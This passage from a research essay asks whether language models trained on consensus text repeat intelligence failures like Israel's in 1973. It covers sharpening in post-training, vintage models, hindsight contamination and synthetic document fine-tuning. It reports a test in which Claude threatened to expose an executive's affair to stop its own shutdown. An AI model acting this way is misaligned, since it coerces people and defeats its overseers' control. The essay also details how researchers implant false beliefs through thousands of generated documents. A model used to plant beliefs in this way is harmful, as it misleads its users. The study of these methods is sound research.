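There is a reason to expect a power rather than some other distortion. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that the people who rate answers prefer familiar text. They examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had scored as equally correct, and found that the raters tended to call an answer more helpful if a pretrained model considered it more probable. The derivation then treats a rater's reward as the answer's true usefulness plus α times the logarithm of its pretrained probability. Developers usually train for reward while penalizing the model for moving away from its pretrained state. If the strength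 of that penalty is β, the best policy is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true usefulness / β)

When two answers seem equally useful, the second factor cancels and only the power remains. Forecasts are good candidates for such a tie, since no rater can know beforehand which one will come true. Squaring is an illustration, the case where α equals β. *Verbalized Sampling* estimated α as 0.57 for one pretrained model and 0.65 for another. We cannot calculate the power for any real assistant from these estimates, because β differs between developers and the estimates used an average per word-piece, not the probability of a whole answer.

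Raters who hold the prevailing view would also reward it directly. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, point out that this kind of training can turn a slight majority among raters into a strong preference in the model. In the 90/10 example, a reward gap that multiplies the odds by nine has the same effect as squaring them, raising them from 9:1 to 81:1.

Dierking and colleagues also trained three models to favour one side of disagreements about values, such as individual autonomy versus group loyalty. The models favoured that side even on topics the training questions didn't cover. With more training, they got worse at giving the opposing answer on request, mostly because they could no longer identify it. An organization that rewarded only reassuring assessments might therefore change the model's default opinion and also weaken its ability to give a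 less reassuring one on request. However, the training in this study was deliberately one-sided, while commercial post-training mixes many aims.

Experiments on output variety suggest that sharpening is common but not inevitable. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), models asked to choose evenly among several options gave the same one in over 94% of calls, but *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that some models vary their answers too much. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026) describes how sharpening also strengthens wrong answers that the pretrained model already preferred.

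Users can produce the same effect without any post-training. Most systems have a temperature setting, which controls how random each word choice is. Lowering it from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities. Another common setting keeps only the most likely words, up to a chosen total probability. If that total is 90%, "war" disappears completely. *Mean Articulation Machines* gives an example with the same proportions, in which 90% of texts credit *Hamlet* to Shakespeare and 10% to Marlowe. A model trained on them would almost always output "Shakespeare" on default settings.

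In that case sharpening gives the right answer, and there is a serious argument that it often will. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model that perfectly imitates a group of experts cannot outperform the best of them if it samples answers in proportion to how often the experts give them. It can outperform them at a low temperature, because picking the likeliest answer amounts to a majority vote. They trained models on chess games between players rated no higher than 1000 or 1300, and the models played at about 1500 at a temperature near zero. A model trained on games by players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, and the researchers attribute this to less variety in the data.

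Majority voting improves accuracy when people make different mistakes. If eleven analysts are each right 70% of the time and err independently, their majority is right 92% of the time. If all eleven rely on one assessment that is right 70% of the time, their majority is also right 70% of the time. Israel's ministers and generals in 1973 all worked from Aman's assessment, so a majority vote among their documents would have favored the concept by a wide margin.

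### What studies of text frequency have measured

The companies that sell the best models keep their training text secret, which makes it hard to check whether frequency in the text drives a model's judgements. The full training text of the OLMo family of models, however, is public. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed 7.4 trillion words and word-pieces of it and counted mentions of 2,000 people, places, organizations, artworks and products. They then repeatedly asked two OLMo models which of two names was more popular, and turned the answers into rankings. The larger model's ranking had an average correlation of 0.795 with the number of mentions, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation.

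Some of that figure comes from the study's design. For each type of name, Mozafari and colleagues took the 200 with the fewest mentions and the 200 with the most, and almost any sensible ranking would separate two such groups. The correlation was 0.31 within the rare names and 0.51 within the common ones. Counting mentions is also a good way to judge popularity, since people write about whoever is famous, so a model that answers this way is not making a mistake.

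In *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested whether 22 open models choose wrong answers because those answers are famous. They wrote multiple-choice questions and varied the fame of the wrong answers, measured by Wikipedia page views, while keeping the question and the right answer fixed. In the hardest version, every wrong answer was more famous than the right one. In that version of one question set, DeepSeek-V2-Lite picked one of the two most famous options 66% of the time, up from 50% when the wrong answers were chosen at random.

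The model's accuracy hardly changed, from 31.2% to 31.1%. Fame seems to have affected which wrong answer it picked more than how often it was wrong. Another model, Gemma-2-9b, improved, perhaps because very famous names were easy to rule out. Better evidence comes from a version with one very famous wrong option and two moderately famous ones, where the accuracy of four models fell by between three and six percentage points. Abdallah and colleagues also tested some stronger commercial models. When every wrong option was more famous than the right one, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 58.7%, and that of o1-mini, which works through a problem before answering, fell from 70.1% to 64.5%. Both models are more than a year old.

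It is unclear how far results about names apply to strategic claims. A computer can count a name because it is a fixed string, but a claim such as "Egypt will not attack this year" has thousands of paraphrases, and most of the texts that support it presuppose it without stating it. Nobody has counted such claims in a training corpus and compared the count with a model's judgements, and Mozafari and colleagues leave events and claims to future work. A model may also have memorised the answer to a question about a name, but it cannot have memorised the answer to a question about next month's war, so it has to rely on something else.

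Frequency may matter more in that situation, because the model has no fact to weigh against it, or it may matter less, if the model reasons from the reports it is given. I think the direction of the effect in both studies carries over, but not its size.

### From answers to the interpretation of evidence

A model could favour "no war" and still interpret new reports well. Even if it wrongly used the squared share of 1.2% as the probability of war, three independent signals, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, would raise its estimate to 44%, which is ample reason to call up reservists.

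However, a model can also learn from its training text how much weight to give such signals. Writers who hold a conception record how they interpret events as well as what they expect. The press dispatch on Sadat's interview reported the threat and, a few lines later, the official reason for ignoring it. A model trained to predict the next word in many such passages would learn that a reassuring explanation usually follows a description of an Egyptian build-up, just as it would learn the writers' forecasts. This seems the most plausible way for a conception in the text to affect how the model interprets evidence.

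Graves worries about this kind of hidden frame and compares it to Kim Philby, the British intelligence officer who spied for the Soviet Union. Philby helped his service turn information into judgement, and a model that drafts assessments would have the same role, although it would have no motive to betray anyone. Graves's evidence is a June 2025 test at the AI company Anthropic. Researchers gave the company's model, Claude, control of a fictional firm's email, and it threatened to expose an executive's affair unless he cancelled its shutdown. Anthropic later suggested that the model had absorbed stories about machines that resist being switched off.

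If that explanation is right, a pattern in the training text shaped what a model did in a situation that nobody had described to it in those terms. Anthropic also reported in May 2026 that the blackmail rate of one of its models had fallen to nearly zero, so developers can train away a pattern once they notice it. A conception is harder to train away, because the people who could correct it are the ones who believe it. Graves argues from analogy here, since the test involved no intelligence reports. Experiments that implant beliefs in models are more directly relevant.

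One way to look for the problem is to compare a model's estimates before and after it reads evidence. *Martingale Score* (2025) defines "belief entrenchment" as a systematic tendency to revise towards one's existing leaning, whatever the evidence. If a reasoner follows Bayes' rule, its estimates should not shift on average. Estimates that start at 10% should still average 10% after reading, over many cases, with some going up and others down. If they average 6%, the model is moving further towards its existing leaning that the claim is false.

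The test would miss a model that treated every report as just as likely in peace as before a war. Such a model would never revise its estimate, so its average would stay at exactly 10%. Shalev read the build-up in October 1973 in nearly this way. An examiner would also have to check that strong evidence changes the estimate.

### Brenner and McBride on surprise and breakthroughs

Joel Brenner, a former head of American counterintelligence policy, doubts that AI can prevent strategic surprise. In *Myth of the AI Oracle* (2026), he recalls that in 1962 the United States stopped flying U-2 spy planes over Cuba for 38 days. Without photographs, CIA analysts concluded that the Soviet Union had not put offensive missiles there, because it had never done anything like it. Brenner thinks a system trained only on historical data is inclined to make the same error.

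Human analysts made this error, so the example shows a weakness in a way of reasoning, not one specific to machines. A record with no past cases also doesn't imply a probability of zero. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard correction, adds one success and one failure to the record. If the Soviet Union had passed up 20 comparable opportunities, the rule would give a probability of 1 in 22 that it would take the next one, which is low but high enough to justify continuing to look for missiles.

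Brenner also writes that "a machine with a point of view can be surprised", which is also true of any forecaster who is honest about uncertainty. Someone who gives each of twenty unrelated attacks a 5% chance should expect about one of them to happen. Surprises would count against a model only if they happened more often than its own probabilities imply.

Brenner's argument that consensus among AI systems would make surprise more likely seems more important. Several AI systems already compete inside the American government, and he expects them to disagree. Models from different companies learn from much of the same text, so their agreement could be as misleading as that of the American and Israeli files in 1973. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Surprise* (Brenner, 2025), a longer article, puts more weight on data that agencies never obtain or that adversaries falsify. Brenner accepts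 there that AI will improve short-term political forecasting.

McBride goes further and argues that language models, as now designed, will never make a scientific or strategic breakthrough, because training makes them likely to repeat common ideas and a breakthrough contradicts several of those ideas at once. A model trained on the physics of 1905 would have continued to assume absolute time and the ether, so it could not have arrived at Einstein's theory of relativity. Telling the model to reject an accepted theory would not solve this, in McBride's view, because the user would not know which theory to reject.

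That answer is somewhat convincing in physics, but less so in intelligence, where an agency can often list the assumptions behind an estimate. Aman's officers could have asked what would follow if Egypt were willing to fight without bombers, or if Syria and Egypt had already agreed on a date, rather than guessing which of their many beliefs might be false.

### The case that a model can escape the consensus

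Consensus text is always only part of the available text. Public writing from the early 1970s included Sadat's speeches, and a collection that included Egyptian newspapers would also have contained the prevailing view in Egypt. The 90/10 split depends on which texts the developers collect, and an adversary's own writers may be divided in quite different proportions.

The training text of a current model also includes more writing on Pearl Harbor, the 1973 war and other surprises than any analyst could read, much of it about how intelligent people explained away the signs. Knowing this history does not guarantee that the mistake won't be repeated, since Israeli officers in 2023 knew the story of 1973 very well and had still formed a new conception. But ordinary training text does include many examples of a consensus that turned out to be wrong, with the reasons.

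A model can reach conclusions that don't appear in its training text. Next-word training rewards whatever helps to predict the next word, and sometimes only working out the answer helps. When Krestnikov trained models on problems without any false solutions, they assigned over 96% of the probability to the correct answer, even on problems absent from the training set. Those models had learned a procedure, and a model that has learned how armies cross canals might likewise infer an attack from a list of equipment, even if newspapers did not predict one.

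Computer science provided an example in October 2026, when OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, as The New York Times reported in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis stated that the time needed to solve 3-SAT must grow exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a set of true-or-false variables can satisfy a list of conditions, each involving three of them. Most specialists believed the hypothesis, and many published results assumed it, so the literature was consensus text in the strict sense. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow, describes the refutation's computer-checked proof and the simpler versions that researchers posted within days. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and reported that an internal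 Claude model had found the core algorithm with no human input.

McBride's claim that breakthroughs are impossible for these systems is therefore false, at least in mathematics. Training on text that presupposes a belief does not prevent a model from overturning that belief. The result is weaker evidence that a model would do so in an intelligence agency, where claims are harder to check than a mathematical proof.

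If a correct but unpopular idea turns up in only 1.2% of a model's attempts, it will appear about twelve times in a thousand, and a program that checks proofs can discard the other 988. Developers can also use reinforcement learning to reward the attempts that pass, which makes the idea more common in later attempts. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that reinforcement learning can recover answers that earlier training stages suppressed, if those answers earn a reward.

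An analyst who sampled a thousand assessments in early October 1973 would have had about twelve warnings of war, 988 reassurances, and no program to check which were right. The analyst would have found out only when the attack came. Wars are too rare to provide many rewards for training, and a correct warning may prevent the war that would have proved it right. The mathematician also has all the relevant premises, but the analyst doesn't know the most important one, what the adversary has decided, and may be looking at evidence that the adversary planted.

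This difference affects where organizations will trust such systems. *Can AI Do Strategy?*, the introduction to the journal issue containing McBride's paper, predicts that AI will enter strategy where its performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest.

Parts of a conception can still be checked. The condition about bombers depended partly on whether ground-based missiles could protect an army that stayed close to the canal. An analyst could have checked this by comparing the missiles' range with the depth of the advance on a map. A model might do the same for every factual claim a conception rests on. If a claim failed, that would be a reason to doubt the whole conception, even though no calculation could show what Sadat intended.

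## Tests on models trained only on text from before a date

Describing the Middle East of early October 1973 to a current language model and asking how likely war is would prove nothing, because the model was trained on histories of the war. If it predicted war, it might be repeating the known outcome, and if it called war unlikely, it might be repeating the view of Aman, which the same histories explain at length. This problem is called hindsight contamination, and it spoils any test of foresight in which the model's training text includes how events turned out.

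### Why telling a model to forget does not work

Economists have studied this problem because they often test forecasting methods on past data. In *The Memorization Problem*, Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether GDP growth would exceed 2.5% in a given quarter, as it had in about half of past quarters. They told the model to ignore everything after 2010. It was right 97.6% of the time for quarters up to then and 98.0% for later ones, so the instruction made no visible difference. For quarters after October 2023, when its training text ended, it was right 40% of the time. That is a large drop, though the 40% is a rough figure because few such quarters had passed.

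Hiding the names and dates does not solve the problem either. Lopez-Lira and colleagues gave GPT-4o the transcript of a company's call with investors after removing every name, number, place and date. The model still identified the company as the furniture maker Ethan Allen and the period as the first quarter of 2018. An anonymous account of two armies massing on two fronts, one of them along a canal, would be much easier to identify.

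Poor answers would be no more informative than good ones, because the model might be imitating a forecaster who doesn't know the outcome. Lopez-Lira and colleagues prove that once a model has seen the outcome, nobody can tell from its answers how well it would have forecast without that knowledge. They also describe how hindsight can change a model's interpretation of earlier text. A model trained only on text up to 2007 might call an article from that year about the housing market optimistic, while a model that has also read about the crash of 2008 might call it negative. In terms of Bayes' rule, hindsight changes the likelihood ratios as well as the starting estimate. For example, bridging equipment at the canal looks more ominous to a reader who knows what it was for.

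Telling a model to ignore what it learned after a certain date seems to work especially poorly for politics. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, gave nine models 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Of these, 201 resolved before the earliest training cutoff among the models and 276 after the latest. The study scored forecasts with the Brier score, the average squared difference between forecast probabilities and outcomes (0 or 1), so lower is better. If an instruction to use only information from before 2023 had worked, the models would have scored equally well on both groups. The instruction closed 48% of the gap overall and 91% on business questions, but only 33% on politics and geopolitics, perhaps because so much is written about elections and wars.

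To check whether the later questions were simply harder, Li and colleagues took questions from the last quarter of 2024, which fell before the end of DeepSeek-V3.2's training but after the end of GPT-5.1's. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although the two did about equally well on questions whose answers neither could have known. The leak did not show in the models' written reasoning. Nearly 99% of the reasoning by models trained to work through problems contained no reference to later events, yet those models had a larger gap than the others (0.097 against 0.067). An examiner who read such reasoning about 1973 would probably find nothing in it from after that year.

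Forecasting studies avoid this problem by asking about events after a model's training ended, but that method cannot be used for events in 1973. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth compare a current model to a historian of the Munich Agreement of 1938 who cannot forget the war that followed. Their remedy is to train a new model without any text about the war.

### How developers build a vintage model

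A vintage model is a language model trained only on text written before a chosen date. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe talkie-1930, the largest vintage model they knew of. They trained its 13 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 260 billion tokens (words and pieces of words) of English text from pre-1931 books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. They stopped at the end of 1930 because that is the cutoff for the public domain in the United States.

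All of this text was originally on paper, and the software that transcribes scanned pages makes many mistakes. In controlled experiments, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same pages. Simple automatic cleaning raised this to about 70%. Newer AI transcribers make fewer mistakes, but they sometimes insert modern facts, which is worse for this purpose than a misspelling.

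The other difficulty is dating the text correctly, since a library may catalogue a book under the wrong year, or a later edition of an old book may carry a new preface. The developers wrote a program that looks for word sequences typical of later writing and used it to remove documents that appeared to contain later text. They then trained talkie to hold conversations, using examples from old etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides, cookbooks and encyclopedias. Finally, they trained it further with the help of two present-day models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged its answers, and Claude Opus 4.6 held practice conversations with it.

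Researchers at the University of Zurich built Ranke-4B, a family of models with cutoffs at 1913, 1929, 1933, 1939 and 1946, according to a summary on daily.dev. With several cutoffs, researchers can ask each model the same question and see when the answer changes. In an online exchange about the risk of later text getting into the training data (vintermann and DGoettlich, 2025), Göttlich said the team drops documents from sources with doubtful dates, uses the latest date when there are several, and checks that the model learns facts from before the cutoff but not after.

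*A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes TypewriterLM, which has stricter post-training. The example answers used in that training contain only words from a historical source document, apart from a short list of function words such as "the".

| Model | Cutoff | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie-1930 | end of 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens, English |
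| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens, English |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946 (five versions) | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |
| Lüshi-1840 | 1840 | 0.98 billion | 1.28 billion characters, Chinese |

The last model in the table shows how easily a cutoff can fail. *Lüshi-1840* (Liu, 2026) first dated each Chinese book by the first dynasty named in its opening lines. The program mistook the surname of Liang Qichao, a writer who died in 1929, for the sixth-century Liang dynasty. The resulting collection was mostly text from before 1644, with twentieth-century material mixed in. Liu then had a current model redate the books from their titles and first lines. An audit of the repaired collection still found at least four books that seem to date from after 1840.

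Even a perfect cutoff excludes only later text and doesn't limit how old the rest can be. Almost 98% of TypewriterLM's text comes from books in Harvard's library collections, and most of the training text dates from between 1800 and 1900. Its answers about the prospects for peace in 1913 would therefore draw heavily on writers who had died long before. A strategic conception belongs to a particular organization at a particular time, and a model trained on a century of books may mix several together.

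### What talkie answered about a second world war

The most relevant result is a single answer from talkie, which the AI news site The Decoder reported. The question was whether a second world war was coming. The answer was no, on the grounds that "the madness of 1914-1918 has passed away" and that the nations had had enough of war and were turning to peaceful pursuits.

The same answer then warned of "smouldering animosities" and "inflammable materials" in Europe. It said fighting might start between China and Japan or between Italy and Yugoslavia, and that "the spark may be applied at any moment". It concluded that peace depended on many factors and that nobody could safely neglect any of them.

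Japan invaded Manchuria, in north-eastern China, in September 1931, less than nine months after talkie's cutoff. Full-scale war between Japan and China followed in 1937. Italy joined Germany in attacking Yugoslavia in 1941. The flashpoints The Decoder reports do not include Germany and Poland, where the European war began in 1939.

This is the closest direct observation so far of a model expressing its period's mainstream hope and its minority fears together. It also complicates the 90/10 split, which treats "war" and "no war" as rival answers, so a single sample shows only one. A longer answer can contain both, as a newspaper editorial would, and talkie included the less popular view without being asked for it. But it put the hope first and made it the conclusion, much as the American analysts of May 1973 described Sadat's reasons for fighting and then judged war unlikely.

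It is hard to say whether the answer was wrong, because it gave no probability or date. Anyone who predicted in 1930 that the next eight years would pass without a world war was right. The answer also began with "no" and included "at any moment" near the end, so almost no outcome could count against it. The fears may also have been more widely shared than they now seem. If commentators worried about China and Japan but agreed that no general war would follow, both halves of the answer were conventional.

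In a similar example from Ranke-4B's developers, the 1913 version names tensions in the Balkans or Austro-German ambitions when asked about the gravest dangers to peace. Those were good answers, since the war of 1914 began with Austria-Hungary's attack on Serbia. However, the question already implies that peace is in danger, and a list of dangers doesn't show how probable each one is.

Both examples show what a model recites, but not whether it would use the hope of peace to explain away new reports, which is what caused the damage in 1973. To test that, researchers could give talkie accounts of Japanese troop movements in the summer of 1931, mixed with reassuring ones, and measure how much its estimate changed. Luo and colleagues propose a general version of this, in which researchers put "future" events in a vintage model's prompt and see how it responds.

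### Why surprise at a sentence is not a probability of war

Levine and colleagues also made a measurement that covers far more events than one conversation. They took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the New York Times feature "On This Day" and calculated how much each one surprised talkie:

surprise = −log₂(probability the model gives the text) ÷ length of the text in bytes

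A byte is roughly one letter. Average surprise rose for events after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues repeated the exercise with 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025 from Wikipedia's timelines. The vintage models predicted the event descriptions less well from around their own cutoffs onwards. Llama-3.1-8B, an ordinary model presumably trained on text about all the events, showed no such decline and even predicted recent ones slightly better. The vintage models therefore probably did worse on later events because they lack the later text, rather than because the descriptions are odder sentences.

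The curve cannot show what people in 1930 could have foreseen, because it measures the probability the model gives to the exact wording of a description, not the probability of the event. At 1.2 bits per byte, the model gives a 100-byte description a probability of 2⁻¹²⁰. At 1.3 bits per byte, the probability is 2⁻¹³⁰, about a thousand times smaller. Both are tiny because a vast number of other sentences could have appeared in the same place, including hundreds that report the same event.

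Surprise also depends heavily on vocabulary. A sentence about Sputnik would have high surprise for talkie because the name is new, even if space flight was predictable. "German troops have invaded France" would have very low surprise, because newspapers reported the same thing in 1914. Low surprise for a sentence about a war therefore doesn't show that the model predicted the war. This may be why surprise rose most for the 1950s and 1960s rather than for the Second World War, whose invasions and treaties were described much like earlier ones, but that is a guess.

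The work on Lüshi-1840 shows that a model's surprise at events in a given year depends on how much training text it had about that year. Liu measured the model's surprise on court annals compiled in the twentieth century and divided it by a modern model's surprise. This ratio was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, and it climbed almost steadily from a low in the 1770s, with no jump at 1840. The court chronicles that make up much of the later training text end in 1820. When Liu added later court records to the training text of a smaller model, the corresponding figure fell from 1.33 to 1.16, and the two versions began to differ in the 1820s, where the added records start.

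Surprise would be more useful for forecasting if researchers compared pairs of sentences that differ only in the outcome. One might end "by December 1931 Japan had sent an army to seize Manchuria", and the other might replace "had" with "had not". If the first sentence's total surprise were three bits higher, the odds would be 1 to 2³, or 1 to 8, a probability of 11%. This figure would still depend on writing habits, since newspapers rarely report that an invasion has not happened. Researchers would need hundreds of such pairs with known outcomes to learn how often events that the model gives an 11% probability actually happen.

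### Leaks, modern teachers and weak models

Talkie's anachronism filter missed some documents. An earlier version with 7 billion parameters could name the laws that President Roosevelt signed in the 1930s, and the 13-billion version can give some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. So talkie might have named China and Japan because a stray postwar document was in its training data. I doubt it, since such a document would more likely have led it to name Germany and answer yes, and Italy against Yugoslavia sounds like a worry of the 1920s, but one answer isn't enough to rule it out.

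To measure how much had leaked, Luo and colleagues asked the chat version of talkie about 1,025 events after its cutoff. It showed real knowledge of 0.9% of them, or about nine, but never also gave the correct year. TypewriterLM had leaks too. Luo and colleagues traced two of them, on the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the American Civil Rights Act of 1964, to long-running serials that the library had dated by their first volume. These rates are low, but the test can only detect knowledge of particular events, so it would miss a general sense that the 1930s ended badly.

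The modern models used in post-training are a more serious problem for the answer about war. During that training, Claude's rating of how well talkie followed instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5, and Levine and colleagues acknowledge that the process makes talkie behave anachronistically. Afterward, the smaller version wrote in the list format of web articles. Present-day assistants also tend to weigh both sides, so the most interesting feature of the answer, its balance between hope and fear, may partly reflect Claude's preferences.

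A researcher could test this fairly easily, because the developers also released talkie as it was before post-training. The researcher could give that version the opening of an editorial from December 1930 on the prospects for peace, have it write a thousand continuations, and count how many predict war and how many mention Japan. This would give proportions instead of an anecdote, with no modern judge involved.

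The models' weakness is harder to correct for. On events from before its cutoff, talkie's chat version gave the right year and some real information only 34.5% of the time, and the best TypewriterLM version did so 6.2% of the time. On an easy school science test, talkie before post-training scored 56%, against 77% for Qwen3-4B, a modern model less than a third of talkie's size. A model like this might fail to predict a war because it had too little information or reasoned too poorly, not because of a shared assumption. Scanning errors probably worsen the problem for political questions in particular, because the software handles complicated page layouts badly, and these are common in newspapers.

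Levine and colleagues planned to release a model at the level of GPT-3 (OpenAI's 2020 model) in the summer of 2026. They estimated that they could collect more than a trillion tokens of old text. In September, their project page still described the model as forthcoming. The vintage models that appeared in October, Lüshi-1840 and the Polish models of *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), extend the method to other languages but use much less text than talkie.

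### Political forecasts remain untested

Researchers have tested vintage models systematically on other subjects. In *Chronologic*, Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026) wrote 866 questions to measure how well a model represents English-language writers between 1831 and 1930. One question is what an Indian nationalist historian of 1922 would have said about Thomas Macaulay's role in bringing Western education to India. The wrong options include the view of a British colonial commission.

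Talkie's developers also trained a "modern twin", a model with the same design, on text from the web, and the benchmark includes both. On questions that ask for a passage from a particular point of view, talkie gave the highest probability to a genuine period answer 24.9% of the time, and the twin did so 13.6% of the time. On filling gaps in period text, the figures were 39.5% and 18.2%. Since the two models share a design, the training text is the most likely cause of the difference. This is good evidence that a model takes on the outlook of its training text, though talkie still missed about three-quarters of the point-of-view questions, which were the harder ones.

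When the models had to write their own answers, commercial systems did better than the vintage ones. But if an agency asked a current model to play an analyst of 1973, its answers could sound right for the period and still draw on later events, because the model was trained on text that describes them.

In another study, *Time Machine Experiments* (2026), people questioned talkie and then predicted its moral judgements about twelve situations. Neither study tested political forecasting.

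Financial researchers have built families of models with a new training cutoff every year, called chronologically consistent models. ChronoGPT has one version for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering*, used such models to test how well a model does when its training text cannot contain the answer. They gave each model a date and asked whether American economic growth in that quarter was above or below 2%. They scored each model by how often it ranked a randomly chosen strong quarter above a weak one, so guessing scores 0.5.

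ChronoGPT's 2011 version scored 0.64 over the whole period and 0.60 on the quarters after 2011, which its training text could not have covered. It apparently had general expectations about dates and eras that happened to fit. A vintage model that predicted war in the Middle East in 1973 might likewise predict war there for every year. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ask it the same question about years when no war broke out and compare its answers.

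None of these models has a cutoff just before the 1973 Yom Kippur War. Ranke-4B's last version stops at 1946, and ChronoGPT's first stops at 1999. StoriesLM, another family with yearly cutoffs, ends at 1963, and its models are very small. Talkie's developers stopped at 1930 because of copyright, which also covers much of what people wrote about Sadat.

The Hamas attack is easier to study. ChronoGPT's 2022 version was trained on no text from 2023, so a researcher could give it that year's public warnings one at a time, along with the official reassurances, and record its estimate after each. The model has about 1.5 billion parameters and may be too weak to give sensible estimates. The published tests of ChronoGPT and its relatives concern share prices and economic growth, so they don't show how such a model would have interpreted the warnings from Gaza.

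## Experiments that train models on documents sharing one assumption

Talkie learned from thousands of writers spread over a long period. An agency that trained a model on its own reports would use a much narrower set of texts, written over years by one organization and mostly based on the same assumptions. Researchers have created a similar situation, mainly to test AI safety methods. They invent a false claim, have a language model write thousands of documents that treat it as true, train a second model on those documents, and measure how much the claim affects the second model's behaviour.

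### Plans to train on classified files

In March 2026 MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was discussing secure environments where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. This training could embed surveillance reports and battlefield assessments in the models, according to the article's opening, which is reproduced in beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*. The Decoder noted that the Pentagon had until then allowed models to read classified data but not to be trained on it. Under the plan, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, company staff would need security clearances to see any of it, and the first tests would use unclassified data.

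Most later news covers where the military uses models rather than what they are trained on. By May, the Pentagon had approved AI from eight companies for networks that carry secret and more highly classified data (Breaking Defense, 2026). By September, about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic's models had moved to other suppliers after a contract dispute (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

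Contracts released after a lawsuit are more relevant. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes the Pentagon's July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies may receive test datasets and briefings on military missions and threats, and the Pentagon hoped for "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" in areas that include intelligence analysis. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes another document that lists the refinement of OpenAI "Mission Models" for national security. OpenAI and the Pentagon call it a draft. The February 2026 agreement has the same heading, but the government blacked out the text beneath it. "Refinement" could mean training on an agency's files, or only adjusting a model after unclassified tests.

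The CIA's plans raise the same question. In the April 2026 speech about AI co-workers, Michael Ellis also said that the tools would sort incoming material, flag trends and compare drafts with the agency's standards for analysis. Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026) reports that the agency had more than 300 AI projects in 2025 and had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time. Ellis expects officers to manage teams of AI agents within a decade. Drafting a key judgment involves choosing which explanation comes first, and sorting reports determines which ones an analyst sees, so the tools could still influence analysts' thinking, even though Ellis promised that the co-worker "won't do the thinking for our analysts". Ellis did not explain what text the tools would learn from. Past key judgments would be an obvious choice, because they show what a good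 one looks like.

### How researchers implant a belief

Researchers call the method synthetic document fine-tuning. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to implant 24 false claims, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One claim was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. They worked as follows:

1. They started from a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences.
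2. A language model listed kinds of document, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, and then ideas for particular documents of each kind. It wrote them out and revised them. This produced 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each, at a cost of roughly $80 per claim.
3. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned the model to predict the text, as in pretraining. A short marker at the top of each synthetic document, together with the web pages, made the model less likely to bring up baking in unrelated conversations.
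4. They tested the result with questions and tasks that did not appear in the training documents.

The tests match the three behaviours that matter for a strategic conception fairly well.

| Behaviour | Test | Example or procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the claim | Open question | Ask about baking temperatures |
| Using the claim | Practical task | Write code for a smart oven |
| Using the claim | Question about a consequence | Ask about safety rules in a commercial bakery |
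| Using the claim | Rough calculation | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |
| Keeping the claim | Warning | Tell the model that its recent training included something false |
| Keeping the claim | Criticism | Ask it to find the error in a text that assumes the claim |
| Keeping the claim | Debate | Have a second model argue against the claim for four turns |

The trained models applied most of the claims in practical tasks and indirect calculations. They also stuck to the claims when told to reason from first principles, and in debates they often argued back with details from the invented documents. Slocum and colleagues had another model, Qwen3-32B, reason for up to 1,200 tokens before answering, with instructions to look for contradictions. The length of the reasoning made almost no difference, and the model changed its position partway through in 10% of cases or fewer.

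Plausibility mattered a great deal. When challenged, models abandoned claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a law of gravity with the wrong exponent. The probability that the model assigned to the false answer before this training accounted for about 60% of the variation between claims on most tests. A strategic conception is relatively plausible. "Egypt will not attack until it has long-range bombers" was once an accurate report of what Sadat thought, and nothing in general knowledge contradicts it.

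High scores on one group of claims, false statements about events after the model's original training ended, are weaker evidence than they appear. The researchers had picked surprising real events, such as the fall of the Assad regime in Syria, and the false version was that they had not happened. Even before training on the documents, the model often preferred the false version. That was a reasonable guess, since most surprising events do not happen, but it means the training accounts for less of the high scores.

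The model trained on the false law of gravity was also inconsistent. It used the law to solve physics problems but identified the error when asked to criticize a text containing the same law. Its critique, like Shalev's testimony, was a poor indication of what it did in practice.

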